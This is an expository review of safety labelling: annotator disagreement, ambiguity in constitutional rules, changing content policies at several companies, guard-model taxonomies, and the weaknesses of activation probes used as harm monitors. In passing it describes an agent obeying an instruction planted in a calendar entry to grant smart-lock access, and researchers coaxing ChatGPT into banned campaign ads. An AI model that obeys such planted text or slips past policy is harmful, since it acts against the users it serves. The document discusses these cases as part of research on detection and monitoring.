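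In a tougher test, GPT-4o edited responses that an annotator had labeled unsafe, changing each one just enough for the fitted model to classify it as safe. If the annotator also switched to "safe", the fitted model had probably captured something that the annotator really used. The annotator and the fitted model agreed on most of the edited texts, but some of these successes are dubious. In one case, the edit left dangerous instructions in place and only added a note that they were fictional, and the annotator, also GPT-4o, switched to "safe".

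The published rule sets should also be compared with caution, because differences between them may come from their imperfect fit to the annotators' labels. The rule set for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has no rule about weapons in general, while GPT-4o's flags any response that mentions weaponry. This doesn't show that Qwen3-4B tolerates weapons, because the regression fitted to the same Qwen3-4B labels gives "weaponry" its second-largest weight. The rule set missed this pattern, along with more than half of what Qwen3-4B labelled unsafe.

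### What the method found in human labels

The researchers then applied the method to the 350 DICES conversations that every rater had judged. They used a separate list of 54 concepts, some describing behaviour, such as "model: changing the subject". For each rater, they looked for rules missing from a rule set fitted to the safety experts' labels.

Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. Oesterling and colleagues count this as a mistake because the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and still others when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute both objections to ambiguity in the policy, which doesn't clearly state whether such responses are acceptable.

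The method found the rules, and the researchers decided which were mistakes by comparing them with the instructions. They acknowledge that the method can show what annotators disagree about but not why. A rater who thinks a chatbot should always confront a racist user has a moral view, which isn't a misreading of the policy just because the policy doesn't address the matter.

In the examples given of all three patterns, the raters were stricter than the experts. But when the experts disagreed with the crowd's majority, the experts were usually stricter, so these patterns don't explain most of those disagreements. Each rater also provided only 350 labels, far fewer than the models did, and the data included the raters the dataset's creators had dropped.

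To look for differences in values, Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, raters with a college education objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, while those with a high school education or less did not. But when a group is almost evenly split, one or two people can change its majority. These results are leads for further research and don't establish that the groups have different values.

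A deeper limitation is that the concepts come from language models. If the list has no concept for reclaimed slurs, no fitted rule can refer to them, even if an annotator consistently exempts them. The DICES list has a single concept called "hate speech or slurs", and Qwen3-4B labelled which conversations contained it. The method treats that label as a fact about the text, even when two raters disagree about whether a joke is hate speech. Using these rules as evidence that people and models share a concept of hate speech would therefore be circular.

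### Measuring ambiguity in the rule itself

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) focused on the rule instead of the annotator. They borrowed from law the idea that a rule is ambiguous if reasonable interpreters reach different verdicts on the same case. They reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its chatbot Claude as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Language models then judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. The main test set had 5,000 conversations.

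The measure of ambiguity is entropy. If a share p of the interpreters answers "yes", then

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five interpreters, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. The researchers average the entropy over all the conversations to score each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, five open models split on more than half of the conversations tested.

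One remedy is to give every judge the same instructions for interpreting a rule, without changing the rule itself. He et al. adapted 12 interpretive strategies from American legal practice. For example, a judge using the "narrow" strategy follows the ordinary meaning of the words, while one using the "broad" strategy follows the rule's purpose. They tested the strategies on the five rules that the five models had disagreed about most.

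The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. Lawmakers do this by hand, and *AI Policy Projector* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024) gives human policy designers a map to work from. He and colleagues instead had a small language model do the rewriting. In the more successful version, they rewarded the model for wordings on which different readings agreed and for staying close to the original text. Here a single judge model applied all 12 strategies in turn, and the five rules were those on which its readings had differed most.

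| Remedy | Rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reading strategy | Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Best reading strategy | Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Best reading strategy | Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Best reading strategy | Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Best reading strategy | Be cautious | 0.56 | 0.42 |
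| Rewriting | Minimise threats to humanity | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Rewriting | Respect privacy, family and property | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Rewriting | Minimise long-term risks | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Rewriting | Respect freedom of thought and religion | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Rewriting | Oppose torture and slavery | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The best reading strategy reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, and rewriting reduced it by 72% to 95%. Rewriting had an easier task, because it only had to make one model's readings agree and was trained against that same model, so the larger reduction doesn't make it the better remedy. No single strategy worked best for every rule, and a few made disagreement slightly worse. For instance, telling the judges to read the rule on human control broadly raised its entropy from 0.64 to 0.66.

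A rule's entropy also depends heavily on the choice of interpreters. The rule on equality had the highest entropy when five models judged it, but its entropy never rose above 0.03 when one model applied different legal reading strategies. The models seem to differ in their default idea of what the rule requires, and the reading strategies don't capture that difference. Entropy therefore can't distinguish ambiguous wording from differences in the interpreters' values or from a judge's mistake.

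How stable a rule appears also depends on which conversations are used to test it. When one model applied the strategies, the rules against hateful content and against medical advice were among the five most stable. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with hate or medicine, so they get the same verdict however the rule is read, even if its boundaries are unclear. A fairer test of a policy category would use posts near its edge.

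Rewriting a rule can also increase agreement by changing what the rule means. One rewrite of the rule on long-term risks, made using prompts without the reward for staying close to the original, required every response to include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. It's easy to check whether a response contains a song, but the rule no longer serves its original purpose. He and colleagues asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. Four of the five rules rewritten with prompts failed this check, while the revisions in the table passed.

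Even the revisions that passed weren't neutral. The original rule on torture requires a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning it. A soup recipe breaks the original rule if it is read strictly but complies with the revised one on any reading, which is probably much of why entropy fell. But the revision also removes a duty to speak out against torture, and whether a chatbot should have that duty is a question of values.

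## How policy categories differ between organisations and change over time

Even if a company removed every ambiguity from its rule on hate speech, other organisations would still use the same name for different categories, and the company might rewrite its own rule a year later. Anyone who claims that a model represents "hate speech" therefore has to specify which organisation's category they mean, and from which year.

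### Two definitions, two labels

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from researchers, social networks, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. Four elements form the core: a form of communication, a target, hostile or demeaning content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic the target group shares. Four others add detail to the core, for example by listing characteristics such as race and religion. The last six add information outside the core: effects on society, effects on individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples, and references to laws.

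In this scheme, the link to a shared characteristic separates hate speech from offensive language. Someone who calls a politician the dumbest in the country attacks a target, but not for belonging to a group. The remark is hate speech under a definition with only the first three core elements, but not under one with all four.

Definitions of hate speech with the same elements can still disagree if they list different protected characteristics. A definition from a 2021 contest in hate-speech detection covers social status and gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example of hate speech. Facebook's definition in the same collection lists ten protected characteristics, and poverty isn't one of them. Two annotators will label the sentence differently if one correctly applies the contest's definition and the other correctly applies Facebook's. YouTube's list includes veterans. The European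 Union's code of conduct covers only public incitement to violence or hatred, and its list leaves out disability, sex and sexual orientation.

Melis and colleagues then put different definitions into the prompts of three small open models and asked them to label posts from three datasets. They scored the answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts, here out of 100. These are the results on HateCheck, a set of synthetic test sentences:

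| Model | No definition | HateCheck's own definition | Lowest and highest score with any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 76.0 to 84.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 73.9 to 81.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 72.2 to 76.3 |

Across all three datasets, changing the prompt changed a model's score by 1 to 9 points. In five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, models scored worse with the definition behind the dataset's labels than with no definition, and that definition was never the best of those tested. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's training data included HateCheck, which may explain why it did well without a definition.

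The labels stayed fixed while the definitions changed, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the model did worse. A model that follows the three-element definition should flag the insult to the politician, but it will lose points for doing so. Wording also affects scores. Llama 3 scored 3.5 points higher with one dataset's own definition than with the researchers' basic one, although the two have the same elements.

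The clearest results come from adding a single element to the definition. When the researchers told Mistral that attacks on someone's personality or opinions aren't hate speech, its errors on misleading but harmless sentences fell from 35% to 23%. But its errors on hate written with altered spellings rose from 21% to 29%, although the exception had nothing to do with spelling. The exception seems to have worked partly as a general instruction to flag less. No definition fixed the worst problem, sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. Llama 3 got 94% of these wrong, probably because it reacted to the quoted words.

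### What gets lost between taxonomies

Whole taxonomies differ as much as single definitions do. A list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is the closest thing to a standard. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 of these hazards to test Arabic language models, and notes that several organisations still keep their own definitions. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 has the same 12 categories plus one for elections.

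Taxonomies that cover the same topic can forbid different things. Suppose a chatbot tells a teacher who earns $60,000 to put a tenth of it into an index fund, and adds that it isn't a financial adviser. The Nvidia rule forbids this because the advice depends on the teacher's situation. The MLCommons hazard, as Abdelnasser and colleagues word it, covers harmful or unqualified advice "lacking proper disclaimers", so the disclaimer probably makes the answer acceptable. The test in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) was whether a qualified person had reviewed the advice.

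Researchers who want to compare guard models have to translate one taxonomy into another. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built RabakBench, a benchmark in the varieties of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil that people use in Singapore. It has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm, and all other misconduct. They mapped the categories of 11 guard models and moderation services onto these six. (Another, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes the policy as input and needed no mapping.)

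Privacy, intellectual property, specialised advice and elections match none of the six categories, so the mapping excludes them. But one of the benchmark's examples of misconduct is a question about how to record someone secretly, and a guard model that flagged it as a privacy violation would get no credit for doing so.

The mapping drops the conditions that define other categories. It turns Llama Guard's "defamation" into "insults", but the MLCommons definition of defamation requires a statement to be verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. The insult "you're so dumb" doesn't meet that definition. A calm, false report that a named doctor poisoned a patient does, even though it isn't an insult. OpenAI's moderation service has a separate category for sexual content about minors, which the mapping folds into sexual content in general. Microsoft's hate category maps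 to "insults or hate", so the mapping doesn't show whether Microsoft's system separates the two.

Another approach is to merge datasets under a new taxonomy. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this with nine datasets in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* to make the GuardZoo benchmark. Aligning the overlapping categories left 19, and merging those that often applied to the same items left 15. Hate speech, discrimination and harassment became one category, which removed a distinction that Ghosh and colleagues had deliberately made in AEGIS2.0, the largest of the nine sources. Frequent overlap is a weak reason to merge categories. Fraud and privacy violations often occur together, but a company may want to treat them differently.

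Mo and colleagues relabelled everything under the new taxonomy because converting the old labels directly would have introduced errors. Three language models from different companies agreed fully on 20,133 of the 32,460 items, and people settled the other 38%. Even one extra category in one model's answer counted as a disagreement.

The four taxonomies treat several topics differently:

| Topic | MLCommons hazards | Llama Guard 3 | RabakBench | GuardZoo |
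|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | Hate speech only | Hate only | Hate and insults, separately | One category |
| Personal privacy | Own category | Own category | None | None |
| Financial advice | Part of specialised advice | Part of specialised advice | None | None |
| Politics | None | Elections | None | Controversial topics and politics |

Existing guard models performed poorly on the new categories. Without further training, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 80 out of 100 for detecting unsafe items in GuardZoo, but averaged only 27 for naming the categories. Part of that gap may arise because the model uses its own category names. Still, guard models seem to differ much less in what they flag as unsafe than in how they categorise it.

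There is weak evidence that harmful texts fall into natural groups, independent of any taxonomy. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) turned the prompts of five benchmarks into vectors and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. Six clusters fitted best by one measure and five by another, fewer than the 12 core categories of AEGIS2.0. The benchmarks covered these clusters unevenly, with one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. The evidence is weak because the researchers used loose statistical thresholds and the benchmarks differ greatly in prompt length, so some clusters may reflect the style of a dataset.

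### How three companies rewrote their rules

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed "hate speech" as "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, records that the company deleted a statement that such speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". Meta also added permissions, including one for "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" (Fortune, 2025), and cited political and religious debate on these subjects as its reason. Blackface and Holocaust denial remained banned. Sharma (2025), in *Meta's recent changes to its Hateful Conduct Community Standards*, reports that the new rules also let users call transgender people "it" and refer to women as property, and argues that this breaches Meta's duties under British law.

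The definition hardly changed. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy lists the same ten main protected characteristics as the older Facebook definition that Melis and colleagues collected. Meta changed what the policy prohibits by adding exceptions, so comparing only the definitions would miss most of the change.

A post that called gay people mentally ill was hate speech under Meta's rules on 6 January 2025 and permitted two days later. A probe trained on labels from 2024 would still flag it. Editing the rules doesn't change anything inside a language model, so a direction that matched the category well can become a poor match.

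OpenAI has revised its usage policies more often. Its changelog goes back to 2021 and includes a rewrite in January 2024. The table compares the 2023 policy with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) and *Usage policies* (2026) on two subjects.

| Version | Professional advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bans tailored financial advice that no qualified person has reviewed, with separate rules on law and health | Bans "political campaigning or lobbying" |
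| October 2025 | Bans tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is involved | Adds election interference and "demobilization activities" |
| November 2026 | Bans "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without a licensed professional | Same wording as in 2025 |

Financial advice had its own rule in 2023, but neither later version names it in the rule on advice. Under the current wording, the ban no longer seems to cover people who ask ChatGPT about their own pensions, because they aren't building a tool for others. OpenAI's changelog entry for the 2026 revision doesn't mention this change. Many people thought the October 2025 policy introduced a ban on professional advice, but PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes archived screenshots that show the same clause in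 March 2025.

OpenAI kept the name of its ban on political campaigning but has since explained the ban in detail. Its help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale. Users may brainstorm slogans or get help with a speech that a person will deliver, but they may not generate campaign emails or individualised messages, even if a person checks each one. Someone who knew only the 2023 phrase could reasonably have thought it banned help with speeches too.

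Like OpenAI, Anthropic started with a broad ban on campaigning, which forbade any use of its products to promote a candidate, party, issue or position. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* reports that this also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, and narrows the ban to uses such as those that are "deceptive or disruptive". The change took effect on 15 September 2025, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, also titled *Usage policy update*. The two companies now use different tests. An honest email to every voter in a town would break OpenAI's rule because of its scale, but Anthropic might allow it.

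### Where the CatQA categories came from

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions for testing the safety of language models. It has 11 categories, each with five subcategories of ten questions. This structure suits research on how models arrange harm categories internally, so it matters what the categories mean.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the 11 categories as a list combined from OpenAI's and Meta's policies. They took the list from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which shows where each category came from. Political campaigning and economic harm appear only in OpenAI's policy. "Tailored financial advice" is also OpenAI's phrase, but the list omits OpenAI's condition that the rule applied only if no qualified person had reviewed the advice. Meta's nearest rule, in its Llama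 2 policy, banned practising a profession without a licence.

OpenAI's list had 14 items in 2023. The researchers left out legal advice, health advice and high-risk government decisions because OpenAI's models mostly complied with such requests despite the ban. In one test, a model gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan from a patient's notes. CatQA therefore includes financial advice but not legal or medical advice partly because of how models behaved in 2023. Any finding that models represent all 11 of CatQA's categories comes from a sample that leans towards categories that models refused.

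The categories changed again when Bhardwaj and colleagues used a language model with no safety training to help fill them in for CatQA, a dataset of questions. OpenAI's examples of economic harm included gambling and multi-level marketing, but CatQA's subcategories for it cover financial fraud and investment scams, among others, which overlap with its separate category for fraud and deception. Weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm. If a model represents two such categories in nearly the same way, this may be because their questions are nearly the same.

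The published sample questions also only loosely match their category names. All five under political campaigning involve fakery, such as false accounts or invented news. The five under tailored financial advice are mostly about exploiting loopholes or otherwise abusing the rules, and none is an ordinary request for savings advice. A direction computed from questions like these might be closer to dishonesty than to campaigning or financial advice.

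CatQA was already out of date when it appeared in February 2024, because OpenAI had rewritten the policy behind it a month earlier. In May 2024, *Safe LoRA* still presented the 11 categories as things that OpenAI and Meta "do not allow". OpenAI's current policy has no general ban on adult content, though it forbids non-consensual intimate content and sexual material involving minors. It names real-money gambling but not economic harm in general. It mentions hate only in "hate-based violence", although other OpenAI rules may cover hateful content.

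Benchmarks preserve old policies because researchers need the same questions and the same definition of a correct answer to compare new models with older ones. Later researchers copy the list of categories from an earlier paper instead of checking the company's website. CatQA, for example, includes a subcategory for erotic text and counts compliance as a failure. If a company decided to allow erotic writing for adults, its model's safety score could fall because the model followed the new rule.

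### Changes in the rule, its application and the content

Suppose the share of posts that a platform labels as hate speech falls from 5% to 3% in a year. The company may have narrowed the rule, or annotators may have applied the same rule more leniently. Or people may have posted less hate speech, or found new code words that annotators don't recognise.

A company can separate changes in a rule, in how annotators apply it, and in the content they label by varying one at a time. If current annotators relabel a sample of last year's posts under last year's rule, any difference from the original labels, beyond ordinary inconsistency, comes from how they apply the rule. If they then label the same posts under the new rule, any further difference comes from the rule. If they label this year's posts under the old rule, any difference from their old-rule labels for last year's posts comes from the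 content. A model trained on labels from several years, with no record of when or under which rule people made them, learns a mixture of all three.

Mo and colleagues tried to control the second kind of drift by reviewing the first 200 conversations themselves and then checking a random sample of new labels every day. Companies' enforcement can also differ from their written rules, so a model's refusals are a poor guide to its developer's policy. When OpenAI's policy banned campaign materials aimed at particular demographics, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation got ChatGPT to write personalised campaign adverts in about five minutes. After the October 2025 revision, ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025).

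GuardZoo gives some idea of how much a change in content affects a classifier when the taxonomy stays fixed. Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard-8B on seven of the nine sources and tested it on the other two. Its F1 for detecting unsafe content was 91 on new items from the seven sources and 37 on the other two, and its average score for naming categories fell from 71 to 19. The two sources may contain a smaller share of unsafe items, which would lower F1 even if the model recognised them equally well. They also differ from the seven in origin as well as date, so the drop doesn't estimate the effect of a year of ordinary change.

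Some new content fits no existing category. Companies wrote most of their categories for text, but AI agents also take actions. In one GuardZoo item, a user asks an agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent follows it. Nothing in the conversation is hateful, sexual or violent. Annotators labelled it as a cyberattack, as unethical behaviour, and under a new category called agent safety. OpenAI's rules have also shifted towards actions. In 2025 the company restricted automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review, and in 2026 it replaced "decisions" with "actions" and added transactions and submissions.

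## Reading a harm category from a model's activations, and how the reading can mislead

To find out whether a model's activations carry the category defined by one company's current hate speech rule, a researcher usually starts by collecting texts that fall in the category and texts that don't. The researcher runs each text through the model and records an activation, then fits a probe to most of the texts and tests it on the rest. At each step, the probe can end up learning something other than hate speech.

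### What else the probe could be learning

Most studies take their harmful texts from one dataset and their harmless ones from another. A common pair is AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a large collection of everyday ones. The two differ in topic, vocabulary and style, and any of these differences could be enough to separate them. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that the punctuation at the end of a prompt separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99.

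Probes for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, have the same problem. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test without a language model, using only the lengths of the texts and their position in the conversation.

Adding more datasets doesn't necessarily help. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, but most of them contained only one kind. A probe can label the prompts in such a dataset correctly just by recognising the dataset. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

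Next, the researcher has to choose a layer and a token. Many use the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. Others average over several tokens or take the largest value of each number in the activation across the prompt. Llorente-Saguer compared the last-token and largest-value methods in four small chat models. The two methods produced harm directions about 73° apart, where 90° would mean they had nothing in common, yet each direction also detected harm well in activations recorded with the other method. So a harm direction found this way is one of several, and it isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

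The text just before the point where the activation is read also affects the result. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after the user's prompt to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to four points. But in two of the three models, asking for a label of "A" or "B" without explaining the letters worked about as well, so the improvement in those models came mostly from the request to classify rather than from telling the model what to look for.

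The third step is fitting the probe. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can perfectly separate almost any few hundred prompts, even with random labels. Success on the training prompts therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the harm category, so researchers test it on prompts they left out. But if those prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, they share the same punctuation, vocabulary and style, and a probe that relies on these features instead of the harm category can still pass the test.

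### Probes that fail on unfamiliar data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined how much of probes' success comes from such shortcuts. They trained probes on the final layer's activations at the last token in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval and harmless ones from Alpaca, for the smallest and largest model in each family.

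| Model | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2 | 81.4 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

The Llama-3.1-8B probe classified 71% of the HarmBench prompts as harmless. Probes on larger models didn't consistently do better. Probes trained on a different harmful dataset, ForbiddenQuestions, did even worse, and the one for Gemma-3-27B detected none of the HarmBench prompts.

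Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns, and ran several experiments to test this. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same familiar data. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. This shows that a classifier can pass the usual test without understanding the prompts, but it doesn't show that the probes passed by counting words.

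In the second, more direct experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, was 99.5% accurate on the original data and 20.6% accurate on the cleaned prompts. Since the cleaned prompts are harmless, the probe still flagged about 79% of them as harmful. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their sentence form but not their harmless meaning, and accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned to associate a certain way of phrasing requests with harm.

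The cleaning method may explain part of the drop. The researchers told GPT-4o to pick replacements that look or sound like the original words, and one of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A language model might well process that as a misspelt question about money laundering, in which case flagging it would be less of a mistake.

Individual words also affected the probes' results. On XSTest, a benchmark with safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80%. Switching to another layer or type of classifier didn't fix this. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data even at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt.

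Finally, Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe. Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.5% of HarmBench, so it could recognise most of the prompts that its probe had missed. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to detect it. This is plausible, but a model that reacted only to alarming words might also do well on the ordinary datasets they used, so the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

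### Probing a model that has learned nothing

If a probe can succeed by detecting words, it should work even on an untrained model. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, checks this using 39 published snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from throughout its training, starting with the random numbers it had before training. For each of seven categories, including hate speech, privacy violation and violence, the researchers computed a difference of means from up to 1,000 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones from Alpaca.

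Probe AUROC was already around 0.9 at the earliest snapshots, and all seven categories followed nearly the same curve through training. An untrained model can't have a concept of hate speech, but a probe can still pick up on vocabulary in its activations. The model assigns each token its own random vector and its layers mix these vectors together, so an activation is a scrambled record of the words in the prompt.

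The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts to share as little vocabulary as possible with the training prompts. In some categories, AUROC at the early snapshots fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. This is still above chance, so the rewriting must have left some clues. For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed close to 1 even in the untrained model.

They also used Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts, using AUROC to measure how well each direction ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with the same sentence form. AUROC was near chance for the untrained model and tended to rise during training, so the trained model seems to carry some information about harm beyond sentence form. With the paraphrased prompts, early AUROC was high again, presumably because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in form.

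This exploratory report covers a single model. LessWrong automatically rejected one posting of it under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. That rule concerns the writing rather than the experiments, and the researchers have released their code. The postings also interpret one result differently. The rejected one suggests that violence and privacy may be easier for the model to capture by meaning, while the revised one points out that an untrained model can't have captured any meaning. The main finding is reasonable to trust because it has a simple explanation and fits with the success of word counting. The exact values and the differences between categories deserve much less trust, since each test set had only about 150 harmful prompts.

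### Do probes read anything beyond keywords?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes on XSTest, where keyword matching should fail. The dataset pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained the probes on most of the prompt types and tested them on a type left out of training, together with its unsafe counterparts. The best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of letters, had an AUROC of 0.728. The probes had 0.878 to 0.931, so they picked up information that the text classifier couldn't.

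Tsatsos mainly wanted to find out whether a probe still works after developers train the model further. He took probes trained on four base models, which have learned only to predict text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other had learned to reason from examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03. A company might therefore be able to keep a probe when it updates a model.

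The probes performed worse on new prompts. Tsatsos also tested them on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but count as safe, and 655 toxic ones. The last two columns show the share of prompts each probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Safe but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |
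| Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B probe | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B probe | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B probe | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |

The advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the safe prompts. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they weren't just flagging everything unfamiliar. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. But some of these errors may be disagreements about labels, because the benchmark's own moderation process assigned the "safe" label, and people often disagree about prompts like these.

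The same probes all had an AUROC of at least 0.944 on an easier comparison, in which Tsatsos kept the toxic prompts and replaced the alarming but safe ones with Alpaca instructions. But a policy's boundary usually falls among the alarming prompts, where the probes did worst.

### A failed threshold and a missing representation

A probe gives each prompt a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a prompt counts as harmful. Suppose that in the training data, harmful prompts score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, so the threshold is set at 3. In a new dataset, harmful prompts score about 2 and harmless ones about −2. The probe now misses every harmful prompt, although it still ranks all of them above the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0 would classify every prompt correctly.

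If harmful and harmless prompts in the new dataset both scored about 2, no threshold would separate them, but the model might still represent the distinction. The original probe may have learned a shortcut, and a new probe trained on better examples might find a direction that does separate them. We would have good evidence that the distinction is missing only if new probes also failed at many layers and tokens. Even then, the model might store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

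We can't tell from the low scores on HarmBench and AdvBench in Wang and colleagues' study which kind of failure occurred, because those datasets have no harmless prompts and one can't calculate an AUROC from them alone. Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that the threshold could be a large part of the problem. In 12 small models, probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca ranked HarmBench prompts above the safe prompts in XSTest with an average AUROC of 0.979, although neither HarmBench nor XSTest was in the training data. But Llorente-Saguer used smaller models and different training data than Wang and colleagues did, and HarmBench and XSTest may also differ in style, which would make ranking easier.

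Tsatsos found both kinds of failure. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts scored lower overall. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the Llama probe would still rank a toxic prompt below an alarming but safe one about a third of the time (AUROC 0.669).

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) studies probes for compliance instead of harm, and found that the threshold was the main problem when moving a probe from one subject area to another. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 to 0.943, but a threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate in one area gave more than 25% in the worst one-twentieth of cases.

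Recalibration doesn't always work. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 450 pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one about the same material. Some probes that ranked ordinary datasets well did much worse on the pairs, and kept making errors after the researchers reset the threshold. One difficulty is that a probe can score the harmful request higher in every pair and still have no single threshold that works across pairs. For example, the harmful and legitimate requests might score 5 and 4 in a pair about explosives, and 2 and 1 in a pair about fraud. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about fraud also flags the legitimate one about explosives.

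Better training data can sometimes fix a probe when changing its threshold can't. Kale and Vishwanath added harmless examples that closely resembled attacks to their probes' training data and changed nothing else. In applications the probes had seen during training, the false-alarm rate on harmless look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. The activations already contained the information needed to tell most of these cases apart, but the probes could fit the original training data without using it.

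When a company uses a probe as a monitor, a wrong threshold is a serious fault because the monitor will allow or block the wrong requests. But a wrong threshold isn't evidence about whether the model has the concept.

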